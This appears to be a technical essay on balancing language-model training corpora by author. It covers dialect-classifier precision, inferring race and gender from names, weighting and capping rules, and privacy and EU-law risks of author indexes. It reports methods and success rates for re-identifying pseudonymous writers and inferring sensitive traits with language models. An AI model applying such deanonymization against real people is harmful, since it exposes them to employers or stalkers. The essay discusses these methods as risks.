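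Detecting grammatical features directly should avoid some of these mistakes. A list of rappers, for example, contains no habitual "be". *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) presents detectors for seven such features, which were 96 to 100 per cent accurate on about 500 sentences from interviews with AAL speakers. But high accuracy means little for rare features, because if only one sentence in a hundred has a habitual "be", a detector that never finds one is still 99 per cent accurate.

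Better detectors would also need more authentic text. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026), in most collections that pair African American Language (AAL) with mainstream English, researchers produced at least some of the AAL text with rules or a language model. A classifier trained on these collections might recognise imitations better than real speech.

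### Why a rare group attracts false labels

Even a much better classifier would struggle, because AAL is rare in web corpora. Suppose 0.5 per cent of documents are in AAL, which is higher than the label rate in any of the 12 corpora. A classifier has a sensitivity (another name for recall) of 80 per cent and a specificity of 99.5 per cent, so it wrongly flags only 0.5 per cent of the documents that are not AAL. In a million documents, the results are as follows:

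| | AAL | Not AAL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 4,975 | 8,975 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 990,025 | 991,025 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 4,000/8,975, or 45 per cent, so most of the flagged documents are not AAL. With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and true share p, the general formula is

precision = Se · p / (Se · p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p))

When African American Language (AAL) makes up only a small share of the text, a classifier's precision depends far more on its specificity than on its sensitivity. Raising the classifier's sensitivity to 100 per cent would improve precision only to 50 per cent, while raising its specificity to 99.9 per cent would improve precision to 80 per cent. A test set that is half AAL would hide this low precision, because the same classifier would have a precision of over 99 per cent there.

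### Correcting the total

If a developer knows the error rates, a standard correction can recover the true share from the flagged share q:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here q is 0.8975 per cent, so p = (0.008975 + 0.995 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.003975/0.795 = 0.005, which is the true share of 0.5 per cent. Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

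The result depends heavily on how accurate the assumed specificity is. The next table keeps the flagged share the same and sensitivity at 80 per cent, and varies only the specificity that the developer assumes.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected share of AAL |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.00% |
| 99.5% | 0.50% |
| 99.3% | 0.25% |
| 99.1% | Slightly below zero |

Measuring a specificity of 99.5 per cent to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 19,000 hand-checked documents that are not AAL. The error rates also have to be measured on text similar to the corpus being studied. Rates from Twitter would be misleading for a corpus full of lyrics sites, and rates from C4 might not hold for RedPajama-v2.

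The C4 audit did not measure the model's sensitivity, because the annotators saw only flagged texts, so the true share of AAL in the corpus can't be calculated. The model labelled about 0.077 per cent of the documents as AAL. If the precision of 42 per cent also held for the unchecked documents with scores below 0.5, correctly labelled ones would make up about 0.032 per cent of the corpus. Dividing that figure by the sensitivity gives the true share, which would be 0.04 per cent if the sensitivity were 80 per cent and 0.16 per cent if it were 20 per cent. The model's errors may therefore have made AAL look either more or less common in C4 than it is.

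The correction cannot fix individual labels. In the example with a million documents, a developer can use it to estimate that roughly 4,000 of the 8,975 flagged documents are in AAL, but not to identify them or the 1,000 AAL documents that the classifier missed. Without other evidence, each flagged document has a 45 per cent chance of being in AAL. The correction is good enough for reporting the composition of a corpus, but if a developer gave the flagged documents extra weight, more than half of that weight would go to documents that are not in AAL.

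### Race and gender from names

When a page has a byline, a developer could try to infer the author's race or gender from the name instead. The standard American method for race, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures for the surname and the person's address:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose 50 per cent of people with a certain surname are White and 45 per cent are Black. The odds that someone with that surname is Black rather than White are then 0.9 to 1. If the person lives in a neighbourhood that contains four times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its White population, the odds rise to 3.6 to 1. Web pages rarely give the writer's address, so a developer would usually have only the name.

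In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested such tools on 19,998 voters from North Carolina, where voters can state their race when they register. The table covers the 17,998 who described themselves as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. WRU is a program that runs BISG, pyethnicity is a neural network trained on voter records, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small language model from 2025.

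| Tool and input | Voters labelled | Right, among those labelled | Right, among all voters | Right, among labelled Black voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRU, surname only | 99.9% | 63.5% | 63.4% | 16.7% |
| WRU, surname and neighbourhood | 99.6% | 74.1% | 73.8% | 62.8% |
| pyethnicity, full name | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 64.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, full name and country | 50.5% | 89.3% | 45.1% | 67.2% |

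Error rates differ greatly between groups. With only a surname, WRU labelled 82 per cent of the Black voters as White, because many Black and White Americans share surnames. A developer who used these labels to measure the share of Black writers would greatly underestimate it. In the full sample, 25 per cent of the voters were Black, but the surname labels implied 5.5 per cent.

Claude Haiku labelled only half of the voters. It refused to answer or replied "Unknown" for the rest, who tended to have names that were harder to classify. It looks best if one counts only the voters it labelled. For comparison, pyethnicity was right 94.1 per cent of the time on the half it was most confident about. Haiku labelled about 82 per cent of the Hispanic voters but only 25 per cent of the Black voters.

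Earlier results for language models were more favourable. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) reported up to 84.7 per cent accuracy on balanced samples of voters from Florida and North Carolina, compared with 68.2 per cent for BISG. For categories used in other countries, accuracy was 74.0 per cent for caste in Indian land records and 64.3 per cent for religious sect among Lebanese voters.

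If a tool gives a probability for each group, adding up the probabilities can estimate a group's size more accurately than counting the most likely labels. With pyethnicity's probabilities, the estimated Black share was within 0.3 percentage points of the true share. But accurate totals did not guarantee accurate comparisons between groups. Among the Black voters, 73.3 per cent were registered Democrats, compared with 20.4 per cent of the White voters, a gap of 53 points. Each predicted group contained members of the others, which made the groups look more alike. Labels from the various tools understated the gap by 36 to 65 per cent, and probabilities understated it by 58 to 81 per cent. A more elaborate statistical model, which estimated race and party together, came within three points of the true gap. A researcher who compares the opinions of inferred groups in a corpus could understate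 their differences for the same reason.

Missing labels cause an error that reweighting, the standard correction, cannot fix. The Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" had an average age of 55, compared with 50 for all Black voters. As with pages lost to filters, reweighting could restore the group's total weight, but older people would still be underrepresented within the group. The true age gap between White and Black voters was 4.3 years. Haiku's labels overstated it by 6.0 years, 4.4 of which came from which voters were labeled.

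Gender is easier to infer from some names than from others. Pipal and colleagues tested five tools on 300 authors cited in political science journals, and each was right for at least 97 per cent of the authors that both it and a human coder had classified. They also tested 10,000 Chinese given names written in the Latin alphabet, many of them deliberately ambiguous. Genderize.io labelled 79 per cent of these names, and its label matched the name's more common gender in 70 per cent of those cases. Haiku labelled only 8 per cent, and its label matched in 85 per cent of those cases. In an earlier survey of 19,924 scholars, which Pipal and colleagues cite, every tool misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents.

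Race and gender are much easier to determine for well-known writers. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used Wikidata and language models to label quoted authors by race and gender, and found errors for only two of the 200 authors checked by hand. Models can draw on published biographies of well-known writers, but few bloggers have one.

### Age, gender and other traits from writing style

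Without an author's name, a classifier has to infer the author's traits from the writing. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) converted each of more than a million Reddit comments into an embedding and trained simple classifiers on the embeddings. The commenters had stated their gender, age, country or personality type. Gender, being American and being under 25 were the easiest traits to predict, and personality was harder.

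Agarwalla and Sayer's scores suggest a fairly weak signal. For gender, their classifier improved macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.25 over always guessing the larger group. If the two groups were equal in size, always guessing one of them would score 0.33, random guessing would score 0.50, and the classifier would score about 0.59. The researchers also chose communities where early tests had worked well, so results for Reddit as a whole would probably be lower. Some comments stated the author's gender outright, with phrases such as "I'm a single male".

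Inferring a trait from text can also lead to circular conclusions. If a classifier treats certain words as signs of a Black author, the texts it labels as Black-authored will contain more of those words. Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech Recognition*, instead labelled Twitter users' race with software that analysed their profile photos. In 83,077 English tweets from hate-speech datasets, a racial slur and some common profanity were more strongly associated with White users. An earlier study that inferred race from the text had found the opposite.

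Photos are not a reliable standard either. The researchers checked the software on 50 users per language, and its label of White or non-White matched the majority view of three annotators for 88 per cent of them on average. But the annotators also judged by appearance, and nobody asked the users how they identified. Still, the reversal shows that a study of how a group writes needs labels that don't come from the writing.

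*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026) reports a small experiment on whether newer language models can recognise a writer's age. Six models had to match three short answers to their writers' ages and genders. The writers, aged 17, 28 and 45, were answering the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" on a college biology exam. Lee chose the answers because they defy stereotypes. The teenager's is the most formal, and the 45-year-old's is a joke about hockey tickets.

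Claude Fable 5 got 94 per cent of the matches right. Three other models did no better than chance (one in three), although their average stated confidence was between 73 and 88 per cent. The weakest model attributed the teenager's answer to an adult in 90 per cent of trials. When the models had to estimate the teenager's age without a list of options, even the best one came within three years only a third of the time. Claude Fable 5's matching accuracy fell to 69 per cent when Lee said that the answers came from a community college exam.

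The experiment's 1,081 sessions all use the same three texts, so they can't show how often models misjudge age in general. They do show that a model can mistake formal writing for maturity. If this is common, a developer who used a model's age labels to give teenagers' writing more weight would miss teenagers who write formally and include adults who write casually.

In Lee's experiment, keeping only the labels that a model was confident about would have reduced these errors for just one of the six models, and only slightly. For two others, confidence had no detectable relationship to accuracy, and the remaining three were more confident when they were wrong.

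## Turning uncertain groups into training weights

Applying these proxies to a corpus gives a developer account numbers for some documents, bylines or web addresses for others, and nothing reliable for the rest. The developer must then turn this mixture into training weights. Some rules for doing so turn small labelling errors into large weighting errors, while others limit the effect of those errors.

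### Combining the proxies

The most reliable identifier should come first, and weaker ones should fill the gaps:

1. If a page has several writers and the raw HTML or a data dump preserves the boundaries between posts, split it into posts.
2. Use an account number or username, paired with its platform.
3. If there is none, use a byline paired with its site, ignoring names such as "admin" and "Staff".
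4. If there is no usable byline, use the hostname, but only where the site seems to have one writer, for example because its about page says "I" instead of "we".
5. Treat everything else as unlabeled, but keep its hostname.
6. Merge groups only on strong evidence, such as a profile and a website that link to each other. Use writing style only to choose among a few candidates, such as the writers on one site.

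Applying the fallback to each page separately can split one author's posts into two groups. If an extractor finds Anna Kowal's name on 30 of her posts and misses it on 20, steps 3 and 4 put the 30 in a group for her name and the 20 in a group for her site. The developer should therefore look at all of a site's bylines together. If they all name the same person, the whole site can usually form one group.

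The developer also needs to estimate how likely each label is to be right. That likelihood varies with the kind of page, so each kind needs its own hand-checked sample. The 24 formats that Wettig and colleagues defined are a convenient way to divide the pages. For each format, a checker could draw 200 groups at random, take two documents from each, and judge from the original pages whether one person wrote both. If 160 of the 200 pairs pass, the estimate is 80 per cent, give or take five or six points. Drawing groups instead of documents keeps the largest groups from dominating the sample. This test finds only merge errors, so the checker also has to look for the same writers under other labels.

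A few pages may be enough to judge a site. Ostendorff found that the quality of three pages from a host correlated at 0.53 with the quality of its remaining pages. Five pages raised this to 0.57, and the gains levelled off at 15 to 20 pages. The study did not cover authorship, which may be harder to judge from so few pages.

If money is short, accuracy in the small sample matters most. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small set with reliable group labels to weight the examples in a larger set without group labels. When the researchers assigned the wrong class to up to 40 per cent of the larger set, accuracy on the worst-performing group fell only slightly.

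The developer can then let uncertain labels count for less:

v = c · v_label + (1 − c) · v_fallback

Here c is the probability that the label is right, v_label is the document's weight if the label were certain, and v_fallback is its weight without the label. Suppose a byline is 80 per cent reliable and would multiply a post's weight by 5, while the fallback leaves the weight unchanged. The post then gets 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 times its ordinary weight.

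*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) describes a more general method that Ghosal and Li proposed in 2023. A classifier trained on a small labelled set estimates the probability that an example belongs to each group, and training divides the example among the groups in those proportions. Both approaches need well-calibrated probabilities. They would have made the results worse with the dialect scores in C4, where the highest scores were the least accurate.

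### What to do with unlabeled text

Suppose a corpus has one million documents of equal length. Of these, 100,000 have keys, such as account numbers, that link them to 10,000 authors. The other 900,000 have no key but come from 40,000 hosts. That is an average of 22.5 documents per host, close to C4's average of 23 per domain. The table compares ways of treating the documents without keys.

| Treatment of the 900,000 documents | Known authors' share of the weight | Average weight of a known author's document, relative to an unlabeled one |
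|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token weighting | 10% | 1 |
| Count each document as its own author | 1.1% | 0.1 |
| Drop them | 100% | – |
| Pool them as one author | 99.99% | 90,000 |
| Group them by host | 20% | 2.25 |
| Hold them at 90% and balance only the known authors | 10% | 1 |

Counting each unlabeled document as its own author creates 910,000 supposed authors, of whom 1.1 per cent are known. A person with ten signed posts then gets the same weight as one anonymous page, which puts identifiable people at a disadvantage.

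Dropping the unlabeled text discards 90 per cent of the corpus and favours people who write where accounts and bylines are common, such as journalists and programmers. Pooling it into one group has almost the same effect, because 900,000 documents then share the weight of one author.

Grouping by host makes the weights depend on how people happen to host their writing, although it looks more reasonable. The known authors would get 67 per cent of the weight if the same 900,000 documents came from 5,000 large platforms, but only 2.4 per cent if the documents came from 400,000 small sites.

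Holding the unlabeled text at its token share avoids these distortions, since identifying some authors doesn't change the total weight of everyone else. This corrects the balance only within the labeled tenth of the corpus, but it still seems the best default, and a developer can add a mild limit on the largest hosts in the other nine-tenths. The same approach works for types of page. If forums, news and blogs each keep their token share, an error in counting forum members cannot reduce the weight given to bloggers.

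### Caps and tempered weights

Equal weighting treats every group as exactly one author, so it is very sensitive to bad groups. Two softer rules limit the damage. A cap counts at most c tokens from any group, so that a group's weight is proportional to the smaller of n_g and c. Tempered weighting gives group g the share

n_g^a / Σ_k n_k^a

where a lies between 0 and 1. Setting a to 1 gives token weighting, and setting it to 0 gives equal weighting.

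Developers often use tempered weights to balance languages. *CINO* (2022) uses them for a model of Chinese minority languages. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) applies them to eleven languages, because sampling in proportion to word count would have made 94.3 per cent of the text English.

Three author groups might have 82, 815 and 10 million words. The first two sizes are the 10th percentile and median for domains in C4. Under token weighting, the largest group has about 12,270 times the weight of the 815-word group. With a = 0.5, weights are proportional to the square roots of the word counts (9.1, 28.5 and 3,162), which reduces the ratio to 111. Token weighting with a cap of 10,000 words per group reduces it to 12.

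The rules also differ in how much they repeat small groups. The next table shows how many times a model would train on each word, on average, in a run as long as C4 (132 billion words). The middle two rows are approximate because they assume domain sizes are log-normal.

| Rule | Group of 82 words | Group of 815 words | Group of 10 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token weighting (a = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
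| Cap of 10,000 words | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.003 |
| Square root (a = 0.5) | 20 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Equal weighting (a = 0) | 103 | 10 | 0.0008 |

With equal weighting, the model trains on an 82-word page 103 times, which risks memorising the page and leaves less training time for new text. Wettig and colleagues capped each topic and format at 6.5 times its natural share to avoid running out of documents.

Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023), in *UniMax*, gave languages more uniform weights but limited how often training could repeat any language's text. This worked better than tempered weighting on multilingual tests, and the advantage persisted in larger models. The second row of the table shows the same idea applied to authors, with every group getting an equal share except where that would mean more than 3.5 repeats.

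Capping each domain at 10,000 words would affect only about 11 per cent of C4's domains but remove roughly 70 per cent of its words, so a training run of the same length would have to repeat the remaining text.

Gentler caps matter more in some corpora than in others. According to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), the most common domain in C4 accounts for less than 0.05 per cent of the text, so limiting each domain to 0.1 per cent would change nothing. But in RedPajama, arxiv.org supplies more than 12 per cent of the documents. In Idahl and colleagues' German academic corpus, ten domains supply 36 per cent of the web-page tokens but only 5 per cent of the documents.

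The developer must also apply the cap to the right unit. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) lists Blogspot, WordPress and Tumblr among that corpus's top domains. A cap by registered domain could hold all the bloggers on each of these platforms, combined, to the limit meant for one person.

Group size should be measured in tokens, because counting documents favours people who write long documents, as *CINO* shows for languages. Suppose one blogger has 100 posts of 200 words and another has 10 posts of 2,000 words, which is 20,000 words each. If a program draws documents from each blogger in proportion to the square root of their number of posts, the second blogger's words appear about 3.2 times as often as the first's.

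Caps are harder to apply when documents have several authors. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, studied how to choose documents so that no person is associated with more than a fixed number of them. A simple greedy method goes through the documents, keeping each one only if none of its authors has reached the limit. In their tests, which included training a transformer, a greedy method did about as well as more elaborate ones in most settings. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) presents a distributed algorithm for the same problem.

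On a forum, this kind of selection could remove a newcomer's only post because a frequent member had replied to it. Splitting threads into posts avoids this. The limit on examples per person should also not be too strict. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making private synthetic data, notes that allowing more than one often helps because the dataset is larger and may be more diverse.

### Creating sites to gain weight

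Any rule that favours small groups gives people a reason to divide their text. If someone spreads n tokens evenly over k sites, the total tempered weight is

k · (n/k)^a = k^(1−a) · n^a

so splitting multiplies the weight by k^(1−a). Using 1,000 sites instead of one multiplies it by 1,000 under equal weighting and by 32 when a = 0.5, but has no effect under token weighting. With a cap, splitting helps only those who have more text than the cap allows.

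In the invented corpus of 1,101 writers, the operator with 1,000 single-page domains had 11 per cent of the weight when weighted by tokens and 47 per cent when each hostname counted equally. Square-root weights would reduce that 47 per cent to 27 per cent, and a cap of 10,000 words would reduce it to 14 per cent.

A cap does not protect against volume. If the operator used a language model to fill every site with 10,000 words, the share would be 77 per cent with the cap and 71 per cent under token weighting. Only removing the text beforehand, by filtering or deduplication, would help much.

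Combining several limits makes manipulation harder. A developer can cap the weight given to each hostname, then each registered domain, then each cluster of sites that appear to share an owner, with exceptions for blogging platforms that someone has checked. The developer can also wait until a site has appeared in crawls for at least a year before giving it extra weight, although this delays the benefit for honest new writers.

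### Upweighting a label that is often wrong

Labels for social groups need even more caution. In the earlier example of a million documents, the classifier flagged 8,975 as African American Language (AAL), but only 4,000 of those (45 per cent) were in AAL, and it missed another 1,000 AAL documents.

Suppose a developer trusts the labels and wants AAL to have 5 per cent of the training weight. Multiplying each flagged document's weight by 5.8 brings the flagged documents to 5 per cent of the total. AAL's true share rises from 0.5 to 2.3 per cent, but the false positives get 2.8 per cent. The 1,000 missed documents are a fifth of all the AAL in the corpus but now have only 4 per cent of AAL's weight. A multiplier of about 14 would bring AAL to 5 per cent, but it would also bring the false positives to 6 per cent.

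Whether this is better than doing nothing depends on what the false positives are. Extra copies of ordinary conversation might do little harm. But in C4, many of the texts wrongly labelled AAL were lists of search terms, and giving those more weight could teach a model that AAL looks like spam.

### What theory and experiments guarantee

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, worked out how random errors weaken balancing. Their model has two small groups, each with a share π of the data, and two large ones. Balancing should give each group 25 per cent of the weight. If a fraction p of labels confuse a small group with a large one, the documents carrying a small group's label make up a share

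m = (1 − p)π + p(1/2 − π)

After balancing by these labels, the group's true share is

s = (1 − p)π / (4m) + pπ / (4(1/2 − m))

If π is 2 per cent and p is 5 per cent, then m is 4.3 per cent, and only 44 per cent of the documents labelled as a small group's belong to it, which is close to the precision in the AAL example. The group gets 11 per cent of the weight instead of 25 per cent. With 10 per cent of labels wrong, it gets 7 per cent. When half the labels are wrong, they are no better than guesses, and the group's share returns to 2 per cent.

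For a simple linear classifier, the researchers proved that as random errors increase, accuracy on the worst-served group falls smoothly towards the level of ordinary training, but never below it. At worst, then, random errors would cancel the benefit of balancing. But authorship errors are rarely random, so the guarantee usually does not cover them. Style models, for instance, confuse people who write about the same topic, and byline extractors make the same mistake on every page of a site.

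In experiments, the harm done by labelling errors varied greatly between tasks. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the rarest groups were those in which a word such as "no" or "never" was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group was about 65.4 per cent without balancing and 74.3 per cent with balancing and accurate labels. It was 69.2 per cent with 5 per cent of labels wrong and 66.2 per cent with 10 per cent wrong, which removed most of the gain. For hair colour in celebrity photographs, balancing still helped a great deal when 20 per cent of labels were wrong, giving an accuracy of 78.7 per cent, compared with 44.3 per cent without balancing and 86.1 per cent with accurate labels.

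Suppose a classifier meets a fairness requirement, such as equal loan approval rates, for the labelled groups. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) proved that it can violate the requirement for a true group by at most γ, the total variation distance between the labelled group and the true one. This distance is 0 if the two groups contain the same kinds of examples in the same proportions, and 1 if they share no kinds of examples.

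For the AAL example, treating every document as distinct gives a distance of 0.55. This guarantees very little, because a classifier that looked perfectly fair on the flagged documents could still be off by as much as 55 percentage points on the real AAL documents.

The researchers also developed two methods that allow for labelling errors. One trains the model for the worst case among possible true groups within a given distance of the labelled one. The other uses a small dataset with both true and noisy labels to estimate how often each group is mistaken for another. In tests on income and credit data with 10 to 50 per cent of labels wrong, both methods met the requirements for the true groups on average, but with more classification errors. Each test had three groups, so the results provide little evidence about how the methods would work on a corpus with millions of authors.

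Another kind of robust training concentrates on whichever group the model currently predicts worst. This could work very badly when the groups are unreliable. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) tested one such method, Group-DRO, on three groups, one of which had wrong labels on 20 per cent of its examples. That group's loss stayed high because the errors were unpredictable, so Group-DRO trained on it alone. In a web corpus, the method might concentrate on a site full of serial numbers because they are the hardest text to predict.

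### Training runs that balanced or capped groups

No published training run appears to have balanced a web-scale corpus by person. Charles and colleagues came closest by giving web domains in C4 equal amounts of training. In each round of their main experiment, a model with 108 million parameters trained on 16 domains, with each domain's text repeated or cut to 1,024 sequences of 128 tokens. Filling that quota from a domain of median size would take more than 100 repetitions of its text.

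After 3,125 rounds, the model had trained on about 50,000 of the 15.6 million domains. In the version closest to equal group weighting, the median loss across validation domains was 4.93, and the middle 80 per cent of losses ranged from 4.38 to 5.40. The experiment included no comparison with ordinary token weighting, so it does not show whether equal weighting helped.

A further test suggests that long visits to each domain are wasteful. With training fixed at about 10.5 billion tokens, the median loss was 4.2 when each visit used 1,024 sequences and 3.6 when it used 16. With the shorter visits, training covered far more domains and updated the model's parameters 64 times as often, and either difference could explain the lower loss.

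Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, reweighted web text without trying to treat authors equally. They chose hosts by their position in the network of links between sites, then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens. Models trained on half central hosts, such as Wikipedia, and half peripheral ones, such as a personal site for creative writing, averaged 41.4 per cent on 23 tasks, compared with 39.8 per cent for uniform sampling. A larger share of text from obscure sites therefore need not harm a model's abilities, although this mixture did not give hosts equal weight.

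Wettig and colleagues considered web domains too fine-grained for reweighting. Their corpus had 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 documents and 14.7 million with fewer. They reweighted topics and formats instead, choosing the proportions to improve two benchmarks, and raised the average score on nine tasks from 51.6 to 54.6.

Equal weights did worse than natural proportions in a small translation experiment. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) fine-tuned a model on scientific sentences from 11 subjects, keeping the amount of training constant. Equal weights helped only the smallest few subjects and generally hurt the medium and large ones. For one subject, English-to-Hausa translation quality fell by 8.3 points. The dataset had only 5,792 sentences, and subjects are not authors, but the pattern is what one would expect when training repeats small groups and neglects large ones.

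Developers of models that recognise writing style do balance their training data by author, since it comes with account names. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) describes a dataset of 40,000 authors with at most 250 documents each. For prolific Wikipedia editors, the sample keeps each editor's overall proportions of articles, discussion pages and other types. *Understanding writing style in social media with a supervised contrastively pre-trained transformer* (2023) describes sampling authors first and then texts, so that people with many texts were no more likely to be chosen. These projects show that sampling is easy once the authors are known. Both also excluded people who write little, the first requiring at least 100 documents per person and the second more than 16 texts.

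### Checks that would reveal failure

Before training, a developer can check the weights for bad groups. The groups with the most text are likely to include some that merge different authors under a label such as "deleted" or "Share this article". Totaling the weights by site owner or page template and sorting the totals can expose operators with many small sites. The developer can also read a few hundred documents sampled in proportion to their new weights. If much of the sample is placeholder pages, the rule is giving extra weight to fragments instead of people.

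A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much text still counts:

N_eff = (Σ_i v_i)² / Σ_i v_i²

Here v_i is the weight of token i, and N_eff is the number of equally weighted tokens that would be about as informative. Under the rough assumptions above, N_eff would be about 27 per cent of C4 with square-root weights, but 1 to 3 per cent if every domain had the same total weight.

To test the grouping, the developer can hide the account names of 1,000 known authors, run the whole procedure, and compare each author's resulting weight with the intended one. The developer can also repeat the calculation with another reasonable grouping, such as registered domains instead of hostnames, to see how much each writer's weight depends on that choice, since a weight that changes tenfold reflects the method more than the writer.

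The most informative check is to train three small models: one with token weights, one with the proposed weights, and one with weights from a sham grouping. To make the sham grouping, the developer shuffles documents among groups while keeping group sizes roughly the same, so the amount of repetition is similar but the groups no longer correspond to authors. The developer then tests all three models on new text by known authors who were absent from training, averaging the loss within each author and then across authors. If the proposed weights do no better than the sham weights, the author labels contributed nothing measurable, and any gain over token weighting came from changing the mix of group sizes.

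## Privacy, consent and law

Per-author balancing works best when a developer can link everything a person has written, but the same links can expose that person. Suppose Anna Kowal, who blogs about bread under her own name, also posts as "northwind" on a forum for people with bipolar disorder. To count her as one person, the developer would have to group the blog with the forum account. But Anna may have chosen the pseudonym so that her employer would never connect the two.

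Linking Anna's accounts would barely change the training weights. In a corpus with a million writers, her share would fall from about two millionths to one millionth, but she could lose a job if the link leaked. Linking the sites of an operator who runs 1,000 single-page sites removes a large distortion and reveals little about anyone's private life. A developer therefore has good reason to link large clusters of sites and leave most people's separate accounts unlinked.

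### Four ways an index can do harm

Linking two accounts can do harm even if nobody learns the writer's name. Northwind may mention a hospital and a year of diagnosis, and the blog may mention a street market and a daughter's school. Few people fit all four details. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87 per cent of the US population.

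Naming an author goes further than grouping their texts, because it connects the writing to someone an employer or a stalker can find. An author index often does this without any extra work, since if one page in a group is signed "By Anna Kowal", her name is linked to the whole group, including the posts by northwind.

Inferring a sensitive trait can harm people whether or not the inference is right. A list of bloggers inferred to be gay or to belong to a persecuted religion endangers everyone on it. Many of them could be listed by mistake, since most of the C4 texts that the dialect model confidently labelled as African American Language had none of its features.

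If the index leaks, people who could not have built it themselves can use it. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) measured how much a stored collection of authors and writing samples helps. Their system listed 20 possible authors for an unsigned news article. The list included the true author in 1.2 per cent of cases when the system had only web search and the model's own knowledge, and in 78.1 per cent when it had the collection. The collection came from the same news datasets as the test articles, which made the search much easier, but a leaked index would give an attacker a similar advantage over the people in it.

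Wrong links add to the damage. In the earlier example of matching ten million documents by style, 79 per cent of the links were wrong even at the strict threshold. Someone who trusted a leaked index containing such links could attribute a stranger's posts to Anna.

### How easily writers can be re-identified

Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models can match pseudonymous writing to a person or to another account. Their systems used both writing style and what people reveal about their work, interests and lives. The table shows the main results.

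| Test | Precision | Share of people correctly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Identify 338 Hacker News users on the open web | 90% | 67% |
| Match 987 LinkedIn profiles to 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 99% | 45.1% (older method: 0.1%) |
| Match earlier and later comments by the same Reddit user | 99% | About a third |
| Match Reddit users across film communities | 99% | 2.8% (older method: 0%) |

The Hacker News users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. A language model removed names, links and other direct identifiers before the test. Lermen and colleagues warn that the resulting profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, because people who link to their own CV are not trying to stay anonymous.

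The film test is closer to the case of someone who reveals little. The system saw only which films people had discussed, when, and how much they seemed to like them. Lowering the required precision to 90 per cent raised the share it matched to 8.5 per cent. At that setting it found 3.1 per cent of the people who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Prolific writers are therefore the easiest to expose, and they are also the people whose weight in the corpus is meant to be reduced by balancing. Even this test may overstate the risk, since both halves of each profile came from one account, and someone who keeps two accounts for different purposes may write less alike in them.

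In one test, the researchers ran their system on 33 partly redacted interviews with scientists about their use of AI. The scientists had been promised some privacy. The researchers judged that the system correctly identified nine of them. For two others, it named people who did not quite fit, and it gave no answer for the remaining 22. Nobody could confirm the matches with certainty.

In the last three tests in the table, every person had a true match among the candidates, but most people on the web have no second account. The LinkedIn test produced about one wrong match for every 220 profiles. If only one person in a hundred had a second account, and the system made wrong matches at the same rate for everyone else, about half of its matches would be wrong, and a developer who linked accounts this way would misidentify about as many writers as they exposed.

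### Personal data under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identified or identifiable living person. The definition includes names, location data and online identifiers, so it covers usernames. The regulation still applies to information published on the open web. It does not cover text from companies and other organisations unless the text concerns identifiable people.

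Data is pseudonymised when codes replace people's names and the key to the codes is kept separately. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v Single Resolution Board* that such data remains personal for an organisation that can reconnect it to people, but may not be personal for a recipient with no reasonable means of doing so. The court also held that a person's opinions are, by their nature, information about that person.

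It is fairly settled that an author index is personal data for the developer who builds it, even if every group has a random number for a name, because the developer has the text and web addresses and can look up who wrote a signed page. Whether the index is also personal data for someone who receives only the numbers is open to argument. The legal test considers all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify the writers, including their cost and the available technology. Lermen and colleagues spent between $1 and $4 per profile on their open-web test, which makes it harder to argue that identification is unrealistic.

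A developer also needs a legal ground for processing personal data. Asking everyone on the web for consent is impractical, so AI companies usually rely on "legitimate interests", which requires weighing their purpose against the effect on the people concerned. Balancing a corpus is a plausible purpose, but it may not justify linking accounts that people have kept apart, particularly when a coarser grouping would work almost as well.

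The EU is considering changes to these rules in a bill called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission wanted to add to the definition of personal data that information is not personal for an organisation that lacks the means to identify anyone. Data protection authorities objected that a definition should explain what personal data is, not what it isn't, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Member states were divided in comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected in March. Austria welcomed keeping the old definition, while Sweden wanted to continue work on a new one.

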